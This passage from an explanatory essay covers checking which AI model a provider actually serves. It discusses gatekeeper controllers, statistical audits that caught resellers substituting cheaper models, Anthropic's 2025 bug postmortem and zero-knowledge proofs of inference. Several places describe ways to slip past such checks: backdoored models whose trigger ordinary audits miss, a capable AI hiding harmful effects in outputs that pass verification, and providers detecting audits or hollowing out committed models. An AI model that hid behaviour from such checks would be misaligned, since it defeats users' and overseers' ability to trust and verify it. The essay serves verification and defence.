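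Even a perfect check covers only the sorting function. The same reply might urge the programmer to install an unsafe library, and the certificate doesn't affect whether that advice persuades her. Her request may have included confidential code, and no proof about the answer can show whether the provider stored or leaked it. The model might also be helping another customer write malware at the same time. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists a more exotic objection to the programme, which is that a very capable AI could hide harmful effects in outputs that pass verification. It could have room to do this because a task usually has many correct programs, and the model chooses which one to send.

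### Gatekeepers

Many outputs are actions that have to happen within seconds, too quickly for a person to read a specification and run a proof checker each time. In a gatekeeper design, engineers instead prove a small program correct once, and that program then screens everything a larger, unverified AI proposes.

Take a water tank that holds 100 litres. Every minute a remote AI proposes how much water to let in, up to 10 litres. A simple backup controller can shut the valve, but this takes a minute, and another 10 litres may flow in meanwhile. The gatekeeper allows a proposal only if

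current level + proposed inflow + 10 ≤ 100.

At 78 litres the gatekeeper allows an inflow of 8, because 78 + 8 + 10 is 96. At 86 litres it refuses the same inflow, because the sum is 104, and the backup shuts the valve with at most 96 litres in the tank. If the tank starts with at least 10 litres to spare, it can never overflow, because every inflow the gatekeeper allows leaves the room that the backup needs after a refusal.

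The proof makes no assumption about the AI, so the tank would stay safe even if the provider swapped the model every minute or the model sent commands designed to flood the building. Ammann describes a general version, the black-box simplex architecture, in which the verifier checks only that the backup could still recover from the AI's next few actions. This is much easier than proving that the AI will behave well indefinitely. The guarantee depends on the valve closing in a minute and the gauge reading correctly, so Ammann would add a monitor that switches to the backup when measurements differ from the predicted values.

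This works because the tank's owner runs the gatekeeper and the valve accepts commands only from the gatekeeper. When a provider runs a gatekeeper on its own servers, the binding problem comes back, as it did with the small program that blocked paracetamol doses above 4 grams. The user has to know that every answer passes through the verified program, that the provider gave the program the right settings, and that nothing alters an answer after approval.

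When a rule concerns only the text of an answer, as the dose limit does, the user can run the small gatekeeper program on their own computer. This doesn't work for rules that protect other people. A filter against instructions for making a pathogen has to run on the provider's machines, because the person asking for the instructions would switch it off. The people the filter protects never see the responses, so they can't check them. They would need evidence from the provider's machines, such as a hardware attestation of which filter was loaded.

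## What queries can reveal about the model behind an API

Most answers from a hosted model come with no proof that the user can check, so it matters which model produced them. A single response rarely shows this, but a few hundred together can be strong evidence that the advertised model did not produce them all. Researchers have found resellers whose "GPT-5" answered more like a small open model. This evidence counts against step 4 of Dickson's argument, where he claims that responses can't show which model produced them.

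### Comparing two sets of answers

An audit of this kind tests a claim, for example that an endpoint (the address to which an API's customers send requests) serves a Llama model exactly as Meta released it. The null hypothesis is that the claim is true. The auditor sends prompts, computes a number from the answers, and rejects the null hypothesis if the number exceeds a threshold that it would not usually exceed if the claim were true. Rejecting a true claim is a false alarm, and accepting a false one is a miss. The power of the test is the probability that it rejects a false claim, so a test with 80% power misses one false claim in five. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

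Suppose that an open model, asked to name a colour, answers "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, while the endpoint gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the open model agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two answers from the endpoint agree with probability 0.5, and so do one answer from each. A standard statistic, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, adds the first two figures and subtracts twice the third:

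0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

If both sources gave "red" 80% of the time, the result would be 0. A real sample never gives exactly 0, so the auditor first measures how much the statistic varies between batches from the open model and sets the threshold above that.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this statistic to whole responses, using a simple measure of how similar two strings are. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of changes to the model. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's weights. Quantized weights or an added watermark could explain the difference without any dishonesty by the provider. But a customer who chose Llama because of safety tests on Meta's version was using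 one that behaved differently.

Cai and colleagues tried this test and others against providers who are harder to catch because they serve a quantized copy of the model or send only some requests to a substitute. Methods that used only the output text did poorly in these cases. The probabilities that some APIs return for each token gave stronger evidence, but many providers don't reveal them.

### What some resellers sold as GPT-5

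The best-documented cases of substitution come from shadow APIs, which resell access to well-known models without saying how they obtain it. They attract customers who can't afford the official API or live where it isn't available. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. It audited eight models on each of three services, or 24 endpoints, with a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap. The tool sends a fixed set of questions and looks for the known model whose answers are closest to the endpoint's.

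Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched the wrong model, and another three matched the right one, but unusually poorly. On two services, the model labeled "GPT-5" was closest to GLM-4-9B, an open model with about 9 billion weights. Two services also appeared to answer requests for DeepSeek-Reasoner with DeepSeek-Chat, which skips the reasoning.

To measure LLMmap's error rates, the researchers built six endpoints, three of which secretly served a substitute model. LLMmap gave false alarms in 3% of trials and missed 5% of the substitutions. The test from *Model Equality Testing* gave false alarms in 4.7% and missed 18.7%. At a 3% rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance is a poor explanation for the eleven failures. But the six endpoints covered only three of the eight claimed models, and the error rates might be higher for the other five.

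A service can match a model's fingerprint and still perform much worse than the official API. All three services' fingerprints matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the services scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, while Google's own API scored 84%. The resellers may have used the right model with different settings, but the audit couldn't establish the cause. A substitute model can also score close to the real one on some benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B, which one service seemed to be selling as GPT-4o-mini, scored 43% on graduate-level science questions, close to the real model's 45%, but only 3% on competition mathematics, where the real model scored 14%.

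Safety research can go wrong in the same way. Under one jailbreak attack, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 out of 1, and the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. A researcher who tested only a reseller's version would have concluded that Google's model was safer than it was. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint doesn't prove which model is running or that anyone intended to deceive. Still, a buyer has good reason to ask for a refund if the "GPT-5" they paid for resembles a much smaller model.

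### When a substitute writes only some of the answers

A provider can save money by using a cheaper model for one answer in ten, which is less conspicuous than replacing every answer. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution and notes that either kind of replacement can result from misconfiguration or cost control as well as misrepresentation. Dilution is hard to detect because most answers are still genuine, so any average over them changes little.

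Legitimate differences in configuration make it harder to detect a substituted model. Providers choose temperatures, add system prompts and penalise repeated words, often without documenting it. An auditor therefore can't compare an endpoint with a single reference version of the model. The null hypothesis has to be that the claimed model is running under some reasonable configuration. A threshold loose enough to allow for all such configurations may also let a substitute pass.

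*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the auditor needs only text from the provider but must have a copy of the claimed model's weights.

1. The auditor runs the claimed model over each returned answer and records how improbable each token was. A token with probability p has a surprisal of −log p. The answer's score is its total surprisal minus the amount the model itself would produce on average, divided by the standard deviation. For genuine answers the score is usually near 0 and seldom above 3.
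2. A higher temperature makes all the answers more surprising at once. The auditor finds the one temperature at which the scores of the whole batch roughly cancel out, and recomputes them with it.
3. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. Running the same procedure on the auditor's own copy, under 16 to 19 honest configurations, gives a limit for each one that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time. The highest of these limits becomes the threshold.

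For long answers from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the threshold was 5 answers in 200. If a substitute writes 10% of the answers, it contributes about 20 of the 200, and the endpoint fails if at least six answers in the batch stand out. These are the test's detection rates for Qwen3.8-27B in that case:

| Substitute for 10% of answers | Answers up to 30 tokens | Answers up to 400 tokens |
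|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The last two rows are for the same model on different hosts. With long answers, the test almost never detected the developer's version, even when that version wrote a quarter of 400 answers. The difference between hosts suggests that the test partly detects how a host runs a model. The test might miss a provider that quietly keeps serving last year's release.

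On 26 real endpoints that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%, even though the auditors didn't know which settings those providers used. The detection rates are less realistic, because Mei and colleagues simulated dishonest providers by mixing real answers from a substitute with answers from their own copy of the claimed model. They also report that two earlier tests, including the one from *Model Equality Testing*, never detected 10% substitution with 200 short requests once the thresholds allowed for the same honest settings. But they adapted those tests themselves, and the original developers might have adapted them better.

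The test still flags some honest configurations as substitutions. One endpoint openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A user who cares about the whole served configuration may want to know about an added prompt, but it isn't evidence that the provider swapped the model. When the honest configurations included no penalties for repetition, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint 27% of the time on short answers. Yet endpoints with weights compressed to 4 bits passed when answers were short.

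### Testing a model whose weights are secret

A user of GPT-6 or Claude can't carry out the first step of that test, because only the provider and its partners have the weights. The user could compare a few hundred answers from this month with next month's. This might show that something had changed, but it wouldn't show that the first answers came from the model the provider had evaluated.

A reseller's API can be checked against the official one. *KBF* (2026) asks both services questions at the edge of what a model knows, where models tend to differ. Across 16 endpoints from eight model families, it detected all 155 of the substitutions that would have saved a reseller money. It also accepted all 16 endpoints that served the right model. Sixteen is a small sample for estimating false alarms, since a test that wrongly rejected 17% of such endpoints would still accept 16 in a row about one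 time in twenty. The larger limitation is that the method assumes the official API serves the right model. If OpenAI or Anthropic changed a model behind its own API, there would be no independent reference to compare it with.

An auditor could instead obtain reference material from the provider in advance. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses reasoning summaries, the short accounts of a model's reasoning that some services show beside the answer. Before launch, the auditor secretly selects a different list of words for each model, about 30% of the vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those words in its summaries. The provider can run the add-on but can't copy it, and the auditor later counts the selected words in published summaries.

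Suppose, to simplify, that each word in an ordinary text had a 30% chance of being on the list. A 200-word summary would contain about 60 such words, with a standard deviation of about 6.5. A count of 90 would be very unlikely by chance, so it would be good evidence that the add-on had been running.

In trials on four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, with false alarms held to 1%, the test detected 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on code. When software translated the summaries into another language and back, detection on the mathematics set fell to 79% on average. For one pair of models, an imitation trained on published summaries passed the test in up to 63% of attempts. Nobody has shown that the method works on a model the size of GPT-6.

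The method also checks only the summary. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that if separate programs produced the summary and the answer, a provider could use the right model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer. Because providers have to volunteer, the scheme would suit procurement contracts and regulators' reviews better than customer complaints, since the buyer or the law gives the provider a reason to cooperate.

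### How many queries are enough

If a substitute model writes 1% of an endpoint's answers, independently of who asks and what they ask, the chance that n queries all miss it is 0.99ⁿ. For 300 queries this is about 0.049, so an auditor who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of getting at least one substituted answer. In general, if the substitute writes a fraction p of the answers, a 95% chance requires about 3/p queries, which is 30 when p is 10%, 300 when it is 1% and 3,000 when it is 0.1%.

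The auditor also has to recognise the substituted answer. If only 30% of the substitute's answers are recognisable, 300 queries have about a 59% chance of turning one up, and a 95% chance requires about 1,000 queries. Tests like API-TAIL flag a substitution only after several odd answers, because genuine answers sometimes look odd too.

If the auditor could recognise every substituted answer and found none in 300, the substitute's share is probably below 1%. More precisely, a larger share would lead to no substituted answers in 300 less than 5% of the time. A user with a proof about the claimed model can apply this bound to the formula q + (1 − q)s for the chance of a safe answer, where q is the claimed model's share of answers and s is the chance that another model's answer is safe. If q is at least 0.99 and s is 0.95, the chance of a safe answer is at least 0.9995.

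This reasoning works for behaviour that turns up at a steady rate across ordinary requests, but not for behaviour that depends on one rare input. For example, a model might write safe code unless the prompt contains a particular string of eight lowercase letters and digits. There are 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, such strings. Someone who knew the string would need only one query to trigger the behaviour, while an auditor who tried a million strings at random would have about one chance in 2.8 million of finding it.

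*Trust from afar*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, reports a similar result. It compares a remote model's answers to chosen challenges with those of a trusted copy of GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model. The remote versions included fine-tuned, compressed and backdoored variants, and one that switched between models. Detection depended more on the choice of challenges than on how the model had changed. The switching version passed challenges made of repeated tokens, but a single mixed challenge exposed it. The backdoored version passed every ordinary set of challenges but failed a single query designed around its trigger. An auditor with a specific suspicion can therefore learn a lot from one query, but cannot write queries for triggers that nobody has thought of.

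### Three bugs at Anthropic

The answers can also change without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse during August and early September of that year. The company said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and attributed the decline to the bugs alone. There is no outside investigation to confirm this, but the account is unusually detailed and not very flattering to the company.

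The first bug began on 5 August and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first it affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

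The second bug, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. The third came from a compiler. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable next tokens. The compiled version sometimes returned completely wrong tokens, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

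None of this required a change to the weights, so an auditor who hashed them would have found nothing wrong.

The routing bug also shows how misleading the 300-query calculation can be. Routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same exchange were likely to go there too. Repeated queries from one customer were therefore not independent. In the extreme case, where each account always uses the same server and 1% of accounts are assigned to a faulty one, an auditor with a single account has a 1% chance of seeing the fault, whether they send 300 queries or 3 million. Sending a few queries from each of many accounts would work much better.

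The misrouting rate also depended on where people bought access. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Of 300 independent queries sent to Anthropic's own API in the worst hour, about 48 would have been misrouted. On Google's service, the chance that 300 queries would include even one misrouted query was little more than one in a thousand.

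Anthropic took weeks to find the faults in Claude, even though it had the weights, the logs and a team of engineers. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. The company had seen more complaints online but had no clear way to link them to particular changes. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) records the company's announcement that it had fixed the bugs, and notes an earlier fault that affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Three days after the announcement, the second of the two issues listed in Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), was found to affect Opus 3 too, partly through user reports.

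Customers noticed something that Anthropic's own checks had missed, which is partly encouraging for outside testing. But the text of the answers they received couldn't have shown them whether the cause was a bug or a cheaper model, and many suspected Anthropic of lowering quality to save money.

### What a failed test justifies

The probability that a failed test indicates a substituted model depends on how common cheating is among the sellers tested. LLMmap detects 95% of substitutions and has a false alarm rate of 3%. If half of a group of resellers cheat, an endpoint that fails has about a 97% chance of being a substitute. If only one provider in a hundred cheats, the chance is 24%, because the 99 honest providers would produce about three false alarms. A second failure would raise that to 91%, but only if the errors are independent. An unusual system prompt could cause both failures,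 so it makes sense to ask the provider about its settings and test again with them before accusing anyone.

Audits can deter providers from substituting models even when the evidence isn't conclusive. An API-TAIL audit with 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on a graphics processor. In the table's third row, with long answers, one audit detected the old release 69% of the time. Five independent audits would detect it at least once about 99.7% of the time. For the honest Qwen endpoints in the same setting, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.2%, so five audits would wrongly flag one of them at most about 1% of the time. A company with a reputation to protect would risk a lot to save a little money on a model that anyone can download. An anonymous reseller would risk less. Four of the 17 shadow services had already closed by the time *Real Money, Fake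 Models* was finished.

All of this assumes that the provider treats an auditor's requests like anyone else's. Auditors can make this more likely by using prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, as API-TAIL does with real conversations, code and mathematics. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites work in which a weaker model, after further training, passed fingerprint tests meant to expose it. Even a large sample of answers can't rule out that a provider recognises audits and serves the right model only during them. *Trust from afar* reaches the same conclusion about statistical tests in general, and proposes that the provider attach to each response a zero-knowledge proof that a committed model produced it.

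## Cryptographic proofs that a committed model produced a response

If every response had to come with a proof of which model produced it, recognising an auditor wouldn't help a dishonest provider, because ordinary users' responses would need valid proofs too. The proof would have to show that the weights behind a published commitment produced this response to this prompt, without revealing the weights. In November 2026 Anthropic released software that does this for a model with 400 billion weights, although proving a response takes far more computing than producing it.

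Dickson's step 5 holds that only continuous inspection can show that the system in use is the one in the safety proof. This is too strong in principle, because a user without access to the data centre can check a cryptographic proof that a committed model produced a response. The harder questions are how much such a proof covers and whether a provider can afford to make one.

### A model with two weights

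Suppose a model multiplies its first input by 4 and its second by 1, then adds the results. For the inputs 1 and 2, it answers 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6. The provider can prove this without revealing the weights 4 and 1, using arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 23.

1. The provider commits to the weights. It picks a secret random number for each, here 7 and 1, and publishes 2⁴ × 3⁷, which leaves a remainder of 9, and 2¹ × 3¹, which is 6. Each weight is a power of 2 and each random number a power of 3.
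2. The user sends the inputs 1 and 2, and the provider answers 6.
3. The provider combines its random numbers in the same way as the model combines its weights, 7 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 9, and sends 9 as the proof.
4. The user raises each commitment to the power of its input and multiplies the results: 9¹ × 6² = 324, remainder 2. The answer and the proof must lead to the same remainder, and they do: 2⁶ × 3⁹ = 1,259,712, remainder 2.

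The check works because multiplying powers of a number adds their exponents. With weights w₁ and w₂, random numbers r₁ and r₂, and inputs x₁ and x₂, the commitments combine to

2^(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) × 3^(r₁x₁ + r₂x₂).

The exponent of 2 is the committed model's answer. Everything the user needs for the check is public or arrived with the response.

The commitments hide the weights, because for any first weight from 0 to 10 there is a random number that would have given the same 9. But with numbers this small the provider could cheat by answering 7 and sending 2 as the proof, since 2⁷ × 3² also leaves a remainder of 2. Finding that false proof requires knowing which power of 3 leaves the same remainder as 2. This is easy to work out for remainders after division by 23, but nobody knows a feasible way to do it on today's computers when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

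The proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals, but answers can reveal a lot. If the user also sent the inputs 1 and 1 and got 5, they could find both weights by solving two equations.

### From two weights to billions

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of a language model separately. The provider commits to the numbers that enter a layer and the numbers that leave it, and proves that the committed weights turn the first into the second. One layer's output commitment has to be the next layer's input commitment, so the provider can't run layer 5 on numbers that layer 4 didn't produce. For exponentials and similar functions, which aren't additions or multiplications, the proof looks up the result in a public table with 65,536 entries. The user accepts the answer only if every layer's proof passes under the published weight commitment and the final commitment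 matches the answer. The proof hides the provider's secrets but not the user's question, which the provider still reads.

Checking takes much less work than running the model because the provider turns its claims into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree in at most d places, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. If the provider's result were wrong, its polynomial would differ from the correct one, and comparing the two at a random point would almost certainly reveal the difference. Song's scheme has about 2¹⁹² points to choose from. The random choices come from a hash of everything the provider has committed to so far, so the user doesn't have to be online to make them and the provider can't know them before it has fixed its claims.

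### Joining a safety proof to an answer

A safety proof and a response proof fit together if both refer to the same commitment, C:

1. Every answer that the weights behind C can give meets the specification.
2. The weights behind C gave the answer y to the question x.
3. Therefore y meets the specification.

One possible specification is that the two-weight model never answers more than 10 when each input is between 0 and 2. If the weights are not negative and add up to 5, the largest possible answer is 2 × 5 = 10. The provider can prove the sum of the weights by publishing it with the sum of its random numbers, 8. The user checks that the product of the commitments, 9 × 6 = 54, and 2⁵ × 3⁸ both leave a remainder of 8. A range proof, a standard type of zero-knowledge proof, can show that each weight lies between 0 and 5. Together, these proofs guarantee the limit for every permitted input,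 and the user needs to check them only once. The sum and the earlier answer reveal both weights here, but a single sum would reveal very little about a model with billions of weights.

Without the second line, the provider could use other weights, such as 9 and 9, and return 27 for the inputs 1 and 2. The safety proof for the weights 4 and 1 would still be valid, just as the safety proof was still valid when the provider with two models sent the paracetamol question to model B.

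Without the first line, the provider could commit to 9 and 9 from the start. Every response proof would pass, because the answers would come from the committed weights, but nobody would have checked whether those weights were safe. Users couldn't detect this from the commitment, which is designed to hide the weights. Song describes a version of this problem called the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a provider announces a large architecture and fills much of it with zeros or simple patterns that need little computing. Customers pay for a large model and get valid proofs of answers from what is effectively a small one. Until someone has examined the weights, a provider's statement that C stands for its best model is therefore no better evidence than the model's advertised name.

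Since nobody has a useful safety proof for a large language model, the first line would have to be a test result for now. An evaluator could demand a response proof with every answer during a test, and users could check their own answers against the same commitment. This would prevent a provider from showing auditors an unbiased model and giving users a biased one, which Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues call fairwashing in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* suggests that a regulator could also require proof that a company serves only approved models, without seeing its weights or hardware. The proofs would not make the tests more thorough, so a hidden trigger that the evaluator missed would still be in the committed model.

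The two commitments must match exactly. A safety result for 16-bit weights doesn't apply to a 4-bit copy with its own commitment, unless a further proof or test covers the copy. The response proof also covers only what the provider committed to. In Song's scheme, a second model that summarises the reasoning or screens the text would need its own commitment.

### What the proofs cost

Proving times have fallen quickly. In Song's survey of earlier systems, ZKML took about an hour in 2024 to prove one run of a GPT-2 model with 81 million weights on 128 virtual processors. In the same year, zkLLM proved a run of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights in about 13 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

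Anthropic released FlashProve, which its Frontier Red Team developed with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), they tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's model with 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token uses only about 17 billion of those weights, and the prover handles only that part. Based on the figures in *Sable* (2026), which describes a competing system, FlashProve takes about a fiftieth of zkLLM's time per weight and token. FlashProve ran on a newer chip, so better cryptography accounts for only some of the gain.

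Proving still took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. A proof for a 1,024-token request is nearly 19 megabytes, so a service handling a million such requests a day would send out about 19 terabytes of proofs daily. The provider takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Users download the 6.5-megabyte commitment once, and checking each proof takes about 21 seconds on one processor thread.

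Users also have to trust the program that checks the proof. FlashProve has a fast verifier in C++ and a slow one in Lean. A formal proof shows that the Lean verifier accepts only the statements its security theorem covers, and the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. But Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code all describe the same system, so people still have to compare them by hand. The program that makes the proofs isn't formally verified. A fault in it shouldn't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak information about the provider's weights.

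Other systems need much less computation because they prove less. In the lightweight scheme of Anchuri and colleagues, the server commits to every intermediate number the model produces, using a tree of hashes that lets it later reveal single numbers and show that they haven't changed. The client picks a number in the output, requests the numbers that fed into it, and checks that the correct weights turn them into the chosen one. It then picks one of those inputs and repeats the check one layer back, until it reaches the original question. An earlier idea of testing isolated numbers didn't work well, because two models may differ noticeably only in their late layers.

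This takes milliseconds, while full proofs take minutes. But the revealed numbers give away information about the model, and the main guarantee covers only a server that runs a substantially different model. A server could instead invent intermediate numbers to fit a false answer. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of doing this and all failed, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that no method works. They recommend the scheme for settings where clients send many queries and cheaters who are caught are penalized.

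In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) report even lower overhead, but a trusted party has to set up the system, and the verifier gets the model. They add that the commitment checks "do not establish provenance". Their method could suit someone who rents a server to run an open model, but it doesn't help a customer whose provider keeps the weights secret.

| System | Largest model tested | Time to prove | Keeps the weights secret |
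|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | about 0.4 seconds per token | Yes |
| NanoZK | One small transformer block, 128 numbers wide | 94 seconds per block | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | about 0.02 seconds per token | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | about 0.01 seconds per token | Yes |
| Lightweight proofs | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | milliseconds per query | No |
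| TensorCommitments | Llama 2 | 1% on top of the time to answer | No |

NanoZK's proving time is for an ordinary processor. Wang projects that proving would take about 14 minutes for the smallest GPT-2 on a graphics processor, and intends the system for medical or legal decisions and later audits, not live chat. Proving also takes longer for longer texts. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), going from 4 tokens to 32 raised proving time by about 1.8 times, a much larger effect than changing the precision of the weights.

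### Why an integer copy is a different model

FlashProve's proofs cover a version of Maverick with whole-number arithmetic and 4-bit weights, so Song's objection to integer copies applies to them. Rounding can change which token scores highest. For example, if one token's score is 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8 and another's is 4.6, the first scores higher. If the model rounds each number before adding, the scores become 2 + 2 = 4 and 5, and the second scores higher.

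Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point serving matched the integer model's top choice at every position. An honest provider therefore couldn't have proved any of these replies under the strict rule, which requires every token to match. Even if the two versions agreed on 99% of tokens, independently, a 500-token reply would match throughout less than 1% of the time.

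The provider could serve the integer version to its customers. The proof would then cover the model customers use, but evaluators would have to test that version, and the provider would have to give up its usual serving software. Alternatively, the verifier could accept any token that the integer model ranks near the top, which FlashProve allows. This weakens the guarantee where it matters most. If the model ranks doses of 4 grams and 6 grams almost equally, the proof would accept either, so it wouldn't protect a patient from the wrong one.

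A provider might also serve in floating point and supply proofs only when the outputs of the two versions match. But whether they match depends on hidden numbers inside the model, so a missing proof leaks information. Song calculates that even if only one response in a million failed to match, an attacker who made about a million requests could learn something the proofs are supposed to conceal.

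*Sable* avoids the mismatch by specifying exactly how the server must round each value, but its proofs are not yet zero-knowledge. Song's FlashProve-Next instead allows for the small differences between honest servers.

### Checking the arithmetic that the server used

Song, who did not co-write FlashProve, designed FlashProve-Next differently. The server runs normally, and the provider proves randomly chosen parts of its computation.

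1. Before launch, the provider commits to the weights and settings it will serve, together with a limit on the rounding error that each type of operation may make.
2. The server answers in ordinary floating point and records intermediate numbers as it goes.
3. When the response is complete, the provider commits to this record. A hash that covers the record's commitment and the visible response selects the pieces to check.
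4. For each selected piece, the proof recalculates the result from the recorded inputs and shows, without revealing either, that the recorded output is within the limit.

For example, storing a number in bf16, a common 16-bit format, may change it by up to one part in 256. If the exact result is 100, a recorded value of 100.3 passes and 102 fails. Each check starts from the numbers the server recorded, so rounding errors don't build up from one layer to the next, and an honest server should pass whatever its batch size.

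On two small models, none of 392,928 honest pieces exceeded the limits, while errors from 8-bit copies of the weights were typically at least 55 times the limit. But the limits depend on how the server computes sums. With a default setting of the software library PyTorch, most results from two types of matrix multiplication exceeded them, by up to 31 times. A provider would have to change this setting. Song's corrected settings slowed the server by 1 to 3%, and in a test on another model, recording the intermediate numbers slowed it by a further 1 to 13%.

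### How many pieces to check

If at least half of the computation is wrong, measured by computing work, a random check lands on a correct piece with probability at most 1/2, and 105 checks all do so with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵.

A cheating provider can try more than once. The hash selects the pieces, so the provider can change a random number in its commitment, see which pieces come up, and repeat this until every check lands on a correct one. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service. The chance that any of them succeeds is at most

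2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹,

or about one in 2.2 trillion.

The full scheme makes 315 checks, 105 in each of three pools: processing the input, computing the answer, and choosing its tokens. With a single pool, a provider could use a long prompt to hide a fake answer. If a prompt has 10,000 tokens and the answer 500, computing the answer is only about 5% of the work, so the provider could use a cheaper model for all of it and stay far below the 50% threshold.

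The guarantee doesn't cover faults below the threshold, so a provider could skip just under half of the computation in a pool, or replace just under half of the tokens, without violating it. The checks would usually catch faults that large anyway, since 105 of them are very unlikely to miss a problem with 40% of the tokens. They are much more likely to miss small changes. If a provider changes 4 grams to 6 in a 100-token answer, 105 checks miss the altered token about 35% of the time, so a provider that retried until they missed it would need about three attempts on average.

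Lower thresholds need more checks. Song gives 205 per pool for a threshold of 30%, 327 for 20% and 691 for 10%. Proving at 10% therefore takes about 6.6 times as much work as at 50%. Even a 10% threshold is too coarse to catch a single dangerous word. The default is sensible for catching a provider that saves money by sending whole requests to a cheaper model, because nearly every piece is then wrong. But a safety proof that covers every answer needs a response proof that covers every token and the computation behind it.

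Song also leaves some ways of saving money out of scope. In one, a provider sets most of the model's internal record of the prompt to zero above a certain layer. Song estimates that this could avoid about 70% of the work on the prompt while only about 4% of the computation counted as wrong. Song considers it too exotic to defend against, since nobody would do it except to fool these checks, and its effect on answer quality is unknown. Excluding it is reasonable for deterring ordinary cost-cutting, but it is a weakness against a provider that sets out to defeat the system.

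A valid proof shows that the provider has a computation that meets these conditions. It doesn't show which machine ran it or when. The provider could produce an answer on one machine and recompute the record on another, although this would take at least as much computation as running the model honestly. The location hardly matters to a user who wants to know whether the committed model would give this answer, but it matters a great deal to someone worried about undeclared copies of the model, because no number of valid proofs can rule out another copy running elsewhere.

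### What FlashProve-Next has been tested on

Song's complete proofs are for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, and a partial test used a relative with 4 billion.

| Model | Random checks | Total time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, first version | 315 | 65 minutes | 150 MB |
| Qwen3-0.6B, later version | 153 | 9.5 minutes | 8 MB |
| Qwen3-4B, later version | 6 | 4.6 minutes | 8 MB |

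The first proof took about 1,000 times as long as the reply, which the model had produced in under four seconds. The later version cut this to about 100 times, with a faster graphics processor and fewer checks. It needs only 153 checks because the user or an auditor supplies a random number after the provider has committed to its record, which makes it harder for a cheating provider to retry. Cheating then succeeds with a probability of at most about one in a million, compared with one in a trillion for the full scheme. Six checks can show that the software runs on a larger model, but a provider that got half the computation wrong would pass all six at least one time in 64.

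Song also ran part of the system on a model with 30 billion weights. That test revealed some of the weights and didn't connect the proof to the text the server sent, so it provides little evidence about whether the system could prove answers from a secret model of that size.

To keep costs down, Song suggests proving only 1% of responses, selected after the provider has committed to all of them. A provider that faked 300 responses would have about a 95% chance of having to prove at least one of them. This could be a strong deterrent, but most users would never get a proof of their own response.

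Song, the preprint's only author, ran the tests. In one set, the verifier accepted an honest response and rejected 13 attacks, including altered weights and a changed system prompt. Song hasn't completed the argument that the later version reveals nothing about the weights. The fast verifier can't yet check complete replies, and the Lean theorems don't cover the code that builds the proofs. Song also hasn't checked the rounding limits for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which providers also use to run models.

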